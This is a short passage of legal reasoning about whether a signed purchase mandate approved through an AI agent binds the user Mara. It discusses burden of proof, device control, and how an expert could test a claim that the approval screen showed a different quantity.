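Mara's statement falls in the last row, and it helps the supplier. She says she approved without reading, which concedes that the phone and the thumb were hers. She doesn't claim that the screen showed something different from what she signed. The supplier couldn't have known how closely she looked, while her firm chose the agent and could have reduced the number of requests. A record showing that the screen was open for one second would make her more believable, but the supplier should still win. If the agent's vendor had flooded her with needless requests, the firm might have a complaint against the vendor.

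To address McCullagh and Caelli's point about the burden of proof, a fair rule would treat the mandate as good evidence of approval unless Mara offered a specific explanation with some support. If she did, the supplier would have to answer it with more than the signature. The rule would be too harsh on her if she had to sign on a device the supplier controlled, because the supplier would hold most of the evidence she needed.

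Suppose Mara had instead said that her screen showed 14 chairs. An expert could test this by running the same approval software on the same mandate. If the software displayed 14 while signing for 40, the arbitrator should reject the claim that she approved 40, even though the signature is valid.
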